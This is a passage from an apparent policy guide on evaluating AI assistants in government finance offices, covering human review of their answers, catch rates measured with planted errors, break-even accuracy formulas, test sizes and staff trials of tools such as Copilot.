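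Chohlas-Wood then simulated two ways software could direct this work. A statistical risk score can rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but the reviewer still has to find it. A language model could read the file and flag a specific discrepancy, such as a payslip that doesn't match the income entered. Under the simulation's main assumptions, review based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that used both scores and flags.

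That result depends heavily on estimates. The simulation assumed that checking one part of a case took ten minutes and had a 50% chance of correcting any errors there, while checking a flag took five minutes and corrected a real error 80% of the time. The advantage held across a wide range of other assumptions, but the study did not test a real flagging tool. Flags also can't show information that is missing from the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned.

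A finance office can still give reviewers something specific to check. "Does the exception for small charities apply?" is easier to answer well in five minutes than "Is this answer right?" The question should come from the office's list of conditions for that class, not from the assistant, because an assistant that missed the exception may also fail to flag it.

For the most expensive cases, the reviewer should find the rule and reach a conclusion before seeing the assistant's answer. This takes longer, but it stops the answer from influencing them. The reviewer should also search the current guidance independently, because someone who only follows the assistant's link may repeat its mistake. In the severance case, two people who checked the same July document would both have approved the payment.

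For questions that don't need approval in advance, the office can check a random sample of answers afterwards, as the Government Digital Service did with answers from its public pilots. Sampling doesn't stop a wrong answer from being used, but it can reveal a pattern of errors. If 5% of answers are wrong and the office checks 25 a week, it has a 72% chance of finding at least one error in a given week. It will usually miss a rare error, so it should check more answers on subjects where the rules have recently changed.

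The table compares these arrangements for an office with 500 answers a week. It allows one minute for opening a source, roughly the extra time participants took in the 308-person experiment, but finance guidance will often take longer to read. The ten-minute figures are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Staff time per week | Can it stop an error before use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user opens the source for every answer | 500 × 1 minute = 8 hours | Yes | Many people skip the check, and the source may be out of date |
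| A supervisor approves every answer | 500 × 4 minutes = 33 hours | Yes | Queues form, and reviewers hurry |
| A second person checks the 100 costliest answers | 100 × 10 minutes = 17 hours | Yes, for those 100 | Someone may put a costly question in the wrong class |
| An expert checks 25 answers afterwards | 25 × 10 minutes = 4 hours | No | Staff may already have acted on the answer |

Combining the user's check, the second person's check and the sample takes about 29 hours a week. That is slightly less than having a supervisor approve every answer, and it allows ten minutes instead of four for each answer where a mistake would cost the most. This is probably the better use of time for most finance offices. Approving every answer makes more sense when the users are trainees or volunteers, as many of Caddy's are, because they are less able to judge the source.

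### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An office can measure its catch rate by giving reviewers answers it already knows are wrong. The caseworker experiment was a test of this kind, because the researchers chose every wrong suggestion in advance. Caseworkers answered only 18.5% of those questions correctly. Their catch rate may have been higher, since some may have rejected the suggestion and then picked another wrong option, but the result shows how low the rate can be when people have no sources.

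The best wrong answers to plant are ones the assistant gave during development, because errors that staff make up may be easier to spot. They should include outdated rules, missing exceptions, wrong figures and citations that don't support the answer. An expert records what is wrong with each one.

To test supervisors, the office mixes answers containing planted errors into the normal queue, attached to realistic but invented questions. Supervisors should know that the office does this, but not when or with which answers. Planted errors should be about as common as real ones. If a quarter of the queue is suddenly wrong, supervisors will look harder, and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. Once a supervisor has decided on a planted answer, the software should show that it was planted, so that nobody uses it.

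Officials who check their own answers need a different test, because giving them a false answer about a real payment would be reckless. They can work through practice cases with the usual documents and time limits, knowing that some of the answers are wrong.

A reviewer catches an error only if they identify what is wrong or reject the answer because of it. Asking for a friendlier tone doesn't count. The office should also record how many right answers reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% without separating right answers from wrong ones.

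Suppose reviewers stop 28 of 40 planted errors. The catch rate is 28 ÷ 40, or 70%, but another 40 errors might have given a different result. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the measured rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

If staff catch 28 of 40 planted errors (70%), the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 55% to 82%. If the assistant gives 50 wrong answers a week, staff would miss about 9 of them at a catch rate of 82% and about 23 at 55%. With 160 planted errors and the same 70% result, the interval narrows to about 62% to 77%.

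The interval is calculated as if each error were an independent trial, which isn't quite true when a few people review them all. If one reviewer handles half the planted errors, the result mostly measures that person's performance. The office should spread the errors among all its reviewers and use the results to improve the process rather than to rank individuals.

The types of error that reviewers miss are often more informative than the overall detection rate. Reviewers who catch 28 of 40 errors, for example, might catch 19 of 20 wrong figures but only 9 of 20 outdated rules. Those reviewers need to see when each rule stopped applying, and telling them to be more careful would achieve little.

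One test isn't enough, because people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. They may accept answers automatically, grow tired of warnings and ignore them, or learn when the tool is reliable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. It recommends separately measuring the effects of first receiving assistance, getting used to it and later losing it.

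A finance office can do a simple version of this by planting errors every few months and comparing new reviewers with experienced ones. It can also occasionally ask experienced reviewers to answer questions without the assistant. If their scores fall over time, they may be losing the knowledge they need to review its answers.

### Does review give false comfort?

Human review may make answers less accurate. In one experiment, caseworkers given high-quality chatbot suggestions would have scored at least 96% if they had copied every one, but they scored 76% using their own judgement. They caught few of the chatbot's errors and rejected many of its right answers. When a suggestion was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help.

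Adding more reviewers can make each of them less careful. An official who knows a supervisor will read the answer may not open the source, and the supervisor may assume the official has already checked it. The office then records two checks even though nobody has compared the answer with the source. Review can also shift blame from the developers to a supervisor who has four minutes per answer, even when the developers could have prevented the error by removing an old document.

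Managers may treat the existence of review as evidence that the answers are safe. The Department of Veterans Affairs defended its contract tool this way. Outsiders can't tell whether review made any difference unless the office reports how many answers its reviewers overturned or tests those reviewers with planted errors.

Even a weak review stops some errors. If reviewers catch half the wrong answers, half as many affect a payment or refusal. The caseworker experiment also removed aids that make review effective in an office, including the rulebook, the case file and colleagues to ask. Caddy's supervisors had the guidance and relevant experience, and they held back or revised one answer in five. Some of those revisions may have been minor, but others probably prevented bad advice.

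Some services also need a qualified person to take responsibility for the advice. Immigration advice in Britain requires accreditation, and SCVO reports that when advisers use Caddy, Citizens Advice relies on an accredited supervisor's approval to meet that requirement.

Review seems most useful when the reviewer has something the assistant lacked, such as the current rule, a fact about the case or enough time to read an exception properly. A reviewer who only rereads a fluent answer adds little. Until an office has measured what share of errors its reviewers catch, it shouldn't use human review as a reason to accept a less accurate tool.

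## Setting the accuracy threshold

An office has to decide how accurate the assistant must be before staff may use it. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a wrong answer, so a single figure such as 95% can't suit every question, though it is easy to explain. A wrong date for a reminder letter means sending another letter, but if the assistant gives an outdated limit on severance payments, the department may face a £300,000 penalty. The threshold also depends on how many wrong answers staff catch, how often they made mistakes before they had the assistant, and how much time it saves them.

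### The break-even formula

An office can combine these factors to find the accuracy at which the tool's costs equal its benefits. The formula uses five quantities:

- a is the tool's accuracy.
- d is the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that staff stop.
- e is the error rate of staff who answer without the tool.
- L is the average cost of an error that nobody catches.
- s is the value of the time the tool saves on each question, less the cost of checking the answer.

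Without the tool, errors cost an average of e × L per question. With it, errors cost (1 − a) × (1 − d) × L, because staff miss a share (1 − d) of the wrong answers, and the office gains s. The two ways of working cost the same when

(1 − a) × (1 − d) × L = e × L + s

Solving for a gives

break-even accuracy = 1 − (e + s ÷ L) ÷ (1 − d)

As an illustration, suppose staff time costs £40 an hour, the tool saves 18 minutes on each question, and checking its answer takes 6 minutes, so the net saving per question, s, is £8. Suppose also that staff get 2% of questions wrong without the tool and catch half of the tool's wrong answers. If an uncaught error costs £2,000, break-even accuracy is 1 − (0.02 + 0.004) ÷ 0.5, or 95.2%. If it costs £100, break-even accuracy is 80%.

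Counting one week's errors confirms the higher figure. A tool with 95.2% accuracy gets 24 of 500 answers wrong. Staff catch 12, and the other 12 cost £24,000. Without the tool, staff would make 10 errors, costing £20,000. The extra £4,000 equals the value of the time saved, at £8 for each of the 500 answers.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Break-even if staff catch none | If they catch 50% | If they catch 80% |
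|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| £500 | 96.4% | 92.8% | 82% |
| £2,000 | 97.6% | 95.2% | 88% |
| £20,000 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 89.8% |

Break-even accuracy depends heavily on the catch rate, so an office shouldn't guess the catch rate. In the earlier example with 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could have been from 55% to 82%. If each error costs £2,000, break-even accuracy is 94.7% at a 55% catch rate and 86.7% at an 82% catch rate. The office should assume 55% until it has planted more errors.

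Once errors are expensive, making them more expensive hardly changes break-even accuracy. With a 50% catch rate, it never rises above 96%, however large L becomes, because at 96% reviewers miss as many errors as staff made before. Break-even accuracy therefore depends heavily on the staff error rate. If staff answered 100 questions and got 2 wrong, their true error rate could be between about 0.6% and 7%, which for £2,000 errors puts break-even accuracy between 85% and 98%.

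### Testing the assumptions

The office gains nothing from the tool at break-even accuracy, so the threshold should be higher. How much higher depends partly on the formula's assumptions, several of which overstate the tool's value.

The formula uses one average cost, L, for all errors. If 49 in 50 errors cost £100 and one in 50 costs £50,000, the average is £1,098, and break-even accuracy is 94.5% instead of 80%. An office that estimates L from a few typical mistakes will probably miss the expensive one. The estimate should also include losses to people outside the office, because a wrong refusal saves the office money and would appear as a gain in its own accounts.

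The tool's errors may also cost more than staff errors did. An experienced official may check large payments carefully and be careless only with small ones, while the tool can be wrong about either. If the tool's uncaught errors cost £4,000 on average and staff errors cost £2,000, break-even accuracy rises from 95.2% to 97.6%.

The thresholds for cheap errors are low only because the tool saves time. If it saves no time, break-even accuracy at a 50% catch rate is 96% for every kind of error, including those that cost £100. In the experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers, the chatbot's suggestions saved almost no time, so an office should measure how much time the tool saves its own staff.

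Another assumption is that staff accept every right answer, which those caseworkers did not. A fuller calculation includes the time officials spend looking up the rule after rejecting an answer, and the mistakes they make in doing so. Suppose they reject a quarter of right answers, catch half of wrong ones, and get 2% of their own look-ups wrong. Break-even accuracy then rises from 80% to 88% for £100 errors, and from 95.2% to 96.5% for £2,000 errors. Even if staff accept every right answer, they have to look up the rule after catching a wrong one. Including that work raises the lowest figure in the table from 50% to 68%.

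The caseworker experiment allows a simpler calculation that needs no catch rate. It uses the share of questions people got right with a right suggestion, with a wrong one and with none:

break-even accuracy = (score with none − score with wrong) ÷ (score with right − score with wrong)

The chatbot's break-even accuracy for all 35 questions is (38 − 18.5) ÷ (73 − 18.5), or 36%. It is 82% for the easy questions and 16% for the hard ones. A chatbot that was right 70% of the time on both would therefore have helped caseworkers with hard questions and made them worse at easy ones. The figures won't apply to finance offices, but the pattern is a reason to set a higher threshold where staff already do well.

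Errors also don't occur independently. This doesn't change the average cost, so the break-even figure still holds over a long period, but it makes losses less predictable. An office that expects 12 uncaught errors a week may have none for two months and then find that one outdated paragraph has produced 100 wrong refusals. A small office might be unable to absorb that loss even if the tool pays for itself on average. Reviewers may miss most of these errors because they rely on the same outdated paragraph.

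### How often staff are right without the tool

An office has to measure its staff's error rate itself, and the audit of the Canada Revenue Agency's phone lines illustrates how much the result depends on the method. The Auditor General of Canada's staff made 167 calls, 150 to general enquiry lines and 17 to a dedicated line for the northern territories. They asked no more than five questions, all about tax and benefits in general rather than a particular person's account. On the general lines, agents spent about 17 minutes on each call and put the caller on hold for 27% of that time while they looked for information or transferred the call, so they had some opportunity to check their answers.

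The auditors also assessed 153 recordings of real calls, 51 in each area. The calls included questions about the caller's own account, such as the status of a benefit application.

| Area | Auditors' calls: accurate | Auditors' calls: complete | Recorded general questions: accurate | Recorded account questions: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
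| Business tax | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

Agents did much better on the general questions in the recordings than on the auditors' questions, possibly because real callers asked easier things, such as how to contact another part of the agency. The samples were also small. Only about a fifth of calls concern general questions, so each accuracy figure in that column probably comes from around ten recordings.

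The Canada Revenue Agency objected to how people were using the 17% figure. Its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* points out that the figure comes from 50 calls about individual tax, that general enquiries make up only about 20% of all calls, and that the auditors never applied the figure to the other calls. It argues that general questions are harder because the answers often depend on a person's circumstances. The agency's own monitoring, which covers more than 100,000 recordings a year, puts accuracy at 92%.

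The objection about scope is fair, but the Canada Revenue Agency accepts the audit's findings in its *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing note for the minister. The sample of 50 calls is small, but the result is too low to be due to chance. If 17% is the share of those calls answered accurately, the true rate for similar calls is probably between 9% and 30%.

The agency's 92% figure warrants more caution than its objection about scope. The auditors checked 51 of the agency's earlier quality evaluations and found that its evaluators had overlooked gaps. On business tax, the evaluators had rated every call in the sample accurate and complete. The auditors agreed that 90% were accurate, but judged only 50% complete. An agency that overrates its own helpdesk will also overestimate how good an assistant must be to match it.

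Satisfaction surveys cannot replace an accuracy test. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but it surveyed callers from fewer than 2% of answered calls and nobody who failed to reach an agent. Callers can also rarely tell whether an answer about tax was right until the agency assesses their return.

A finance office that gives staff the same test as the tool should let them use their usual documents and take a realistic amount of time. Graders shouldn't know which answers came from the tool.

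### Is "better than staff" a good standard?

Some people would let staff use an assistant as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than they do, and the argument for this is strong. If staff get 10% of answers wrong without the tool and 6% wrong with it, an office that handles 500 questions a week makes 20 more errors for each week it waits for a better tool. A fixed requirement of 99% accuracy would also hold the tool to a standard the office has never met.

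An assistant might also make answers more consistent. Boileau, Canada's taxpayers' ombudsperson, suggested that AI could help contact centre agents see what the tax agency had told people in similar situations (The Canadian Press, *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation*, 2026). Boileau still wanted people to make the decisions on tax accounts.

But if staff do badly, the standard becomes far too easy to meet. If an office set e to the 8% error rate from the agency's monitoring, break-even accuracy would be 83%, assuming a 50% catch rate, errors that cost £2,000 each and £8 of time saved. With the 46% error rate from the auditors' calls about business tax, it would be 7%. For individual tax, the formula gives a negative number, so any tool would pass.

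The arithmetic is correct, but these results are absurd as thresholds. When staff are wrong most of the time, almost any assistant would be an improvement, and the office should fix that problem whether or not it buys one. The Canadian agency had some inexpensive ways to start. Accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, while handling time and keeping to the schedule counted for 45%. The agency spent over 130,000 hours evaluating calls in 2024–25, but this led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. A fair test would compare the assistant with staff whom the agency had trained and assessed on accuracy.

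The auditors also put six questions to publicly available AI tools, which answered five correctly. This 83% score is far above that of the phone agents, but it could easily mislead, because with so few questions the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

An assistant that makes no more errors than staff can still do more harm, because it may repeat one misreading to everyone who asks.

The office should therefore treat "better than staff" as a minimum requirement. It should compare staff who use the tool with staff who don't. It should also set a limit on uncaught errors that doesn't depend on how accurate staff are without the tool. For example, if no more than 2% of answers may be wrong after review and staff catch half the tool's errors, the tool must be at least 96% accurate, even if staff alone are right only 54% of the time.

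### Error limits in public finance

Finance offices already work with limits on error, and it is tempting to take an accuracy threshold from one of them. If auditors tolerate 2% of misspent money, for example, 98% accuracy might seem the natural standard for an assistant. Three of these limits are:

| Limit | What it measures | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (European Union) | Money the EU paid out against its rules or national ones | The auditors treat the error as material |
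| 10% (United States) | A federal programme's improper payments | The agency fails to comply with the payment rules |
| 6% (SNAP) | A state's overpayments and underpayments, added together | The state has to pay part of the benefits |

The European figure of 2% is a materiality level. The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on the EU budget* (2025) defines a material error as one likely to influence the decisions of people who use the audit report. The estimated error rate in spending has been above 2% for years. Apelblat (2026), in *The devil in the details*, reports that the rate rose from 3.6% in 2024 to 3.8% in 2025, and that the auditors gave an adverse opinion on spending for the seventh year in a row.

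In the United States, an improper payment is one that an agency shouldn't have made or that it made in the wrong amount, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal agencies’ estimated improper payments rose to $186bn in 2025*. Agencies must keep each programme's improper payment rate below 10%. Manchester Times' *$186 billion in federal payment errors likely an undercount* reports that nine of the 14 agencies subject to this test had at least one programme above that limit. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) attributes about 82% of the estimated $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2025 to overpayments. It also lists 19 programmes with rates of at least 10%, including six above 25%.

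The SNAP limit comes from HR1, the 2025 law that also changed the programme's eligibility rules. As Congress passed it, the law requires states with an error rate of 6% or more to pay 5% to 15% of their benefit costs from fiscal year 2028. A state's share rises with its error rate.

None of these limits can serve directly as an accuracy threshold, because they measure money rather than answers. Suppose an office makes 99 payments of £1,000 and one of £100,000, and asks the assistant about each. If the assistant is wrong only about the large payment, and the office should not have made that payment, 1% of answers are wrong but about half the money is misspent. If the assistant is instead wrong only about ten small payments, and the office should not have made any of those ten, 10% of answers are wrong but only about 5% of the money is misspent.

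A wrong answer also usually wastes only part of the payment. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025* notes that in most American overpayments and underpayments, the improper amount is a small fraction of the payment. If an office pays £1,050 to a claimant who should receive £1,000, the answer behind the payment was wrong, but about 5% of the money was misspent.

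Some misspent money doesn't involve a wrong decision about what to buy or whom to pay. The American totals include payments that lack the documents to show whether they were proper. The European Court of Auditors counted an error at a French biogas plant, now in use, because the owner awarded the construction contract to a company in its own industrial group without the required market consultation.

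Wrong refusals have the opposite effect, because they can make the office's answers look more accurate in the official rate than they are. When an office turns down a charity that qualifies, it makes no payment, so auditors have nothing to sample. An assistant that was too strict could lower the rate of misspent money while giving many wrong answers.

These rates also describe payments after staff have made whatever checks they make, whereas a tool's accuracy describes its answers before review. If payments are of similar size, an office can convert one into the other approximately:

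share of money misspent = (1 − a) × (1 − d) × share of the payment lost in an average uncaught error

If the limit is 2%, review catches 50% of errors and an average error loses 40% of the payment, the tool needs to be 90% accurate. If each error loses the whole payment, it needs to be 96% accurate. Both calculations assume the tool's errors can use up the entire 2%, leaving no room for fraud, typing mistakes or late documents.

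The auditors' practice of assessing different kinds of spending separately is more useful to an office than their limits. In 2024, the European error rate was 5.2% for spending under complex rules, while simpler payments based on entitlement, such as student fellowships and direct aid to farmers, were free of material error. The overall rate of 3.6% was a poor guide to either kind of spending, just as a tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it applies exceptions.

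### How many questions a test needs

A tool that scores above the threshold in a test may still fall below it in use, because the result depends partly on which questions the office happened to choose. If a tool gets 61 of 100 questions right, its true accuracy is probably between 51% and 70%, by the Wilson interval in the previous section. A 100-question test couldn't detect a gain as small as the one point KemenkeuGPT gained from fine-tuning.

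To show that a tool is more than 95% accurate, the office can calculate how likely the test result would be if the true accuracy were exactly 95%. The chance of getting 59 questions right in a row would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Because this is below 5%, a perfect score on 59 questions is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that accuracy is above 95%. With 58 questions the chance is 5.1%, which is slightly too high. If the tool gets one question wrong, the office needs 93 questions in total to reach the same conclusion.

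A small test is hard to pass, even for a good tool:

| Wrong answers permitted | Questions needed | Chance that a 97% accurate tool passes | Chance that a 99% accurate tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 28% | 87% |

A tool that is 97% accurate would need a test of more than 600 questions to have an 80% chance of passing. An office that can't run a test that large could accept a lower level of confidence, but it should decide that before seeing the results. Lower thresholds need far fewer questions. Getting 14 out of 14 right, or 21 out of 22, is enough to show accuracy above 80%. These numbers apply to each class of question separately, so an office can save a lot of work by testing only the classes that staff ask about most.

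The office must also fix the number of questions in advance. If it stops testing as soon as the score looks good, a tool is more likely to pass by chance. Repeated submissions create the same problem. If developers submit five versions of a tool, each exactly 95% accurate and each tested on a new set of 59 questions, there is a 22% chance that at least one version gets a perfect score.

A test gives less information about a tool's accuracy when several of its questions cover the same rule. Suppose a test has five questions on each of 20 rules, or 100 in total. A tool that misreads one rule may get all five questions on it wrong. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of questions per rule and r is the correlation between results on the same rule. If r is 0.5, the divisor is 3, and the 100 questions give about as much information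 as 33 independent ones. The office should cover many rules with one or two questions each, rather than a few rules in depth.

Comparing the tool with staff takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. Suppose a test of 100 questions has 16 of these, and the tool is right on 12. If the two were equally accurate, the tool would do at least that well about 4% of the time, the same chance as getting 12 or more heads in 16 coin tosses. That is reasonable evidence that the tool is more accurate, although it doesn't show how much more.

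### A separate limit for severe errors

A tool can meet its accuracy threshold and still be too dangerous to use. Suppose one tool gets 4 of 100 questions wrong and each error would cost £100. Another gets only 2 wrong, but one of those errors would cost £50,000. The second tool is more accurate but would do far more damage. The formula can include such errors in the average cost, but the estimate will be poor because so few occur.

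The office should define severe errors before the test and set a separate limit for them. Severe errors might include those that lead to spending without legal authority, take money from someone entitled to it who can't wait for an appeal, or commit the office to a large sum it can't recover. Graders mark these errors separately. If the test finds one, the office should withhold approval for that class of question until the developers have found the cause and the tool has passed a test with new questions.

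A test can find no severe errors even when the tool makes them. A tool that makes a severe error in 1% of its answers has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without one. If a test of n questions finds no severe errors, the office can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, which is 3% for 100 questions and 1% for 300.

If an office will tolerate one uncaught severe error in 1,000 answers, and staff catch half of the tool's severe errors, the tool can make at most two in 1,000. To show that it meets this limit, the office would have to test it on about 1,500 questions and find no severe errors. If two experts each spend five minutes on every answer, grading will take them a combined 250 hours.

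An office can reduce the testing it needs by stopping severe errors outside the assistant. For example, the payment system could block any grant above a certain size until a second official, who hasn't seen the assistant's answer, enters the paragraph that permits it. If a trial with planted errors showed that this control stopped 95% of severe errors, the assistant could make up to 20 severe errors per 1,000 answers, and a test of about 150 questions would be enough. Where no such control exists and the office can't run the larger test, it should mark that class of questions "refused" and have staff ask the person responsible for the rule.

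## Running a staff trial and reading the survey

A tool that passes its test may still do badly in daily work. The test doesn't show what staff will type when they are in a hurry, whether they will open the source while a minister's office waits for a reply, or whether they will still use the tool after three months. To learn these things, an office runs a trial, in which some staff use the tool on real work for a fixed period, and measures the results.

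Staff habits can matter as much as accuracy, and a test set cannot reveal them. Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reported that some caseworkers in a Los Angeles pilot checked clients' benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that the chatbot existed. Others thought they already knew the answer or preferred the official website.

Staff act on the answers during a trial, so the trial should include only the classes of question that passed the test, with human review from the first day. Before the trial, the office chooses a comparison group and measures how staff work without the tool. Once the trial begins, the office logs every question and has experts grade a random sample of the answers. The survey comes last because its replies are hard to interpret without the other measurements.

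### Choosing a comparison group

A trial with unemployment-benefit adjudicators in Colorado shows why a staff trial needs a comparison group. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool that drafts questions for adjudicators to send to claimants and employers. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old cases, alternating weeks with and without the tool. Software timed each draft, and six quality reviewers and senior managers compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them. The tool doesn't answer staff questions, but the same trial design would suit an assistant that does.

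All eight adjudicators rated the tool useful, and half believed it saved time. The average saving was four seconds per case, which could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers found no overall difference in quality.

Comparing the model's drafts only with past work would have made the tool look like a success. Reviewers preferred the model's own drafts to those the agency had originally sent by 54% to 31%, with the rest tied. But they also preferred the drafts that the trial's adjudicators wrote unaided to the agency's originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, they had no backlog, and people often take more care when they know they are being studied.

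The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, suggests three ways to form groups at random. An office can give only some staff access, give staff access at different times, or give everyone access and encourage only some of them to use it. Staggered access probably suits most finance offices, because everybody gets the tool in the end. If managers want volunteers, the office can draw lots to decide which volunteers start first. The results will then apply only to keen staff, but keenness won't explain the difference between the groups, because both are made up of volunteers.

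Colleagues share answers, so if half a team has the tool, the other half will soon benefit from it. Assigning whole teams to work with or without the tool avoids this. An office with only three or four teams would learn little that way, because one unusual team could decide the result. It could instead have each team alternate between weeks with and without the tool.

### Measuring the baseline

For about four weeks before the tool arrives, staff in both groups should record a sample of the questions they look up, the answers they settle on and the time they take. Experts grade these answers by the same rules as the tool's. Both groups keep recording during the trial, and the office then calculates:

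effect of the tool = change in the group with the tool − change in the comparison group

Suppose wrong answers that staff act on fall from 6% to 4% in the group with the tool, and from 6% to 5% in the comparison group. The tool then accounts for a fall of 1 percentage point, not 2. The other point might have come from staff taking more care because they were recording their answers.

A comparison group also helps separate the tool's effects from those of the financial calendar. The Australian Treasury started a 14-week trial of Microsoft's Copilot the week after the government's annual Budget. Its *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) warns that normal changes in workload and stress may have affected the results. A comparison group would have gone through the same changes.

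The office should also ask staff before the trial what they expect from the tool. *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys of staff at Britain's Department for Business and Trade before and after they received Redbox, an internal AI tool. Australian staff answered similar questions about Copilot. Before the trial, only 6% expected it to help with a quarter of their work or less, but afterwards 59% said it had helped that little, according to the Australian Treasury (2025).

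### Two British trials of a general office assistant

The largest government trials have tested Copilot, a general office assistant that drafts emails, summarises meetings and searches files. None of them measured how accurately Copilot answers questions about finance rules, but their methods are still useful to a finance office.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits system, gave Copilot licences to 3,549 central office staff between October 2024 and March 2025. Jobcentre staff didn't take part. DWP (2026) surveyed all licence holders, of whom 1,716 replied (48%), and 9,300 colleagues without licences, of whom 2,535 replied (27%). It compared the groups using regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for differences in others, such as age and grade.

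About 90% of users said that Copilot saved them time. The regression estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day per task, averaged across eight tasks such as writing emails and searching for information. The estimates for the eight tasks add up to more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users reported saving more than an hour.

The 19-minute estimate also depends on how DWP adjusted for users' interest in AI. Licences had gone to volunteers and to people whom colleagues nominated, and these users were much more interested in AI than the comparison group. Adjusting for that interest raised the estimate from 11 minutes to 19. This is surprising, because keen users might be expected to exaggerate the savings, and correcting for that would lower the estimate. DWP suggests that keen staff spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of the saving. That may be right, but the survey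 asked users to recall their original interest after they had started using Copilot, and using it may have affected their answers. A short survey before the trial would have avoided this problem.

DWP also reports better work, but it measured this by asking staff how satisfied they were with their own output, and nobody graded the work.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) describes a smaller trial that went further in checking what users reported. The department had 1,000 licences from October to December 2024. About 70% went to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. In November it asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. The response rate was 32%, which gave 300 usable diaries.

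The evaluators counted time spent with Copilot as a loss if the person didn't use the output, or did the task only because Copilot was available. This cut the average saving on searches for existing information from 1.1 hours to 0.7, and on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. A finance office should make the same adjustment so that it doesn't count unused answers as time saved.

The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. A second analyst scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

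| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 minutes | 21 minutes | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 11 minutes | 19 minutes | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 13 minutes | 42 minutes | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 4.3 | 4 |

Each group had only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain any of these results. Still, the diaries recorded a time saving on data analysis, whereas the Copilot users under observation were slower and less accurate. On slides, Copilot users finished sooner but made far more mistakes, which a question about time saved would not have revealed. The department concluded that bias had little effect on the time savings in the diaries, but the observed results for two of the four tasks contradict those savings.

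In the diary, 22% of respondents said they had come across false or misleading information that Copilot had presented as fact, and 43% said they hadn't. The others were unsure, hadn't used Copilot or didn't answer. The 22% is the share of respondents who noticed such errors, so it doesn't measure how often Copilot's answers were wrong. It also depends on how people used Copilot, because someone who uses it to polish emails will see fewer invented facts than someone who asks it for information.

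The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, although it collected little data on this. Colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement either.

### Who takes part and who replies

Selection can make a tool look better than it is, because keen people volunteer for the trial and those who like the tool are then more likely to answer the survey. At the Department for Business and Trade, volunteers held about 70% of the licences but returned 82% of the diaries, so they were roughly twice as likely to reply as staff chosen at random.

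The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between these two groups. It treated its respondents as representative, while warning of unknown biases. But the comparison covers only people who returned a diary, so it can't show what the other 68% thought.

Only 32% of participants returned a diary, and 72% of those were satisfied. The share of all participants who were satisfied could therefore be anywhere from 23% (0.72 × 32%), if nobody else was, to 91%, if everyone else was. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but the survey alone can't narrow it down.

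In Canberra, 218 staff took part in the trial, and the response rate for short surveys during it fell as low as 26%. The evaluators suspected that people who found Copilot unhelpful or stopped using it had ignored the surveys, and the trial's coordinators had seen unhappy users lose interest. In the final survey, only 2% of respondents said they had never used Copilot.

An office can check for this problem by comparing the usage logs of people who replied with those of people who didn't. If the people who didn't reply asked far fewer questions, the survey mostly reflects the views of enthusiasts. The office will probably learn more from short phone calls to ten of the people who didn't reply than from another reminder email.

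### Nava's pilot and falling use

The closest published trial of a question-answering assistant comes from benefits casework, not finance. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The pilot included a comparison group and tested Nava's chatbot, which answered questions about benefit programmes from approved sources and linked to them.

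About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, and they typed an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined during the pilot, and was higher at organisations that had to deal with clients quickly than at those that managed cases over a long period. A few heavy users emerged at sites with active training, encouragement from managers and help from colleagues.

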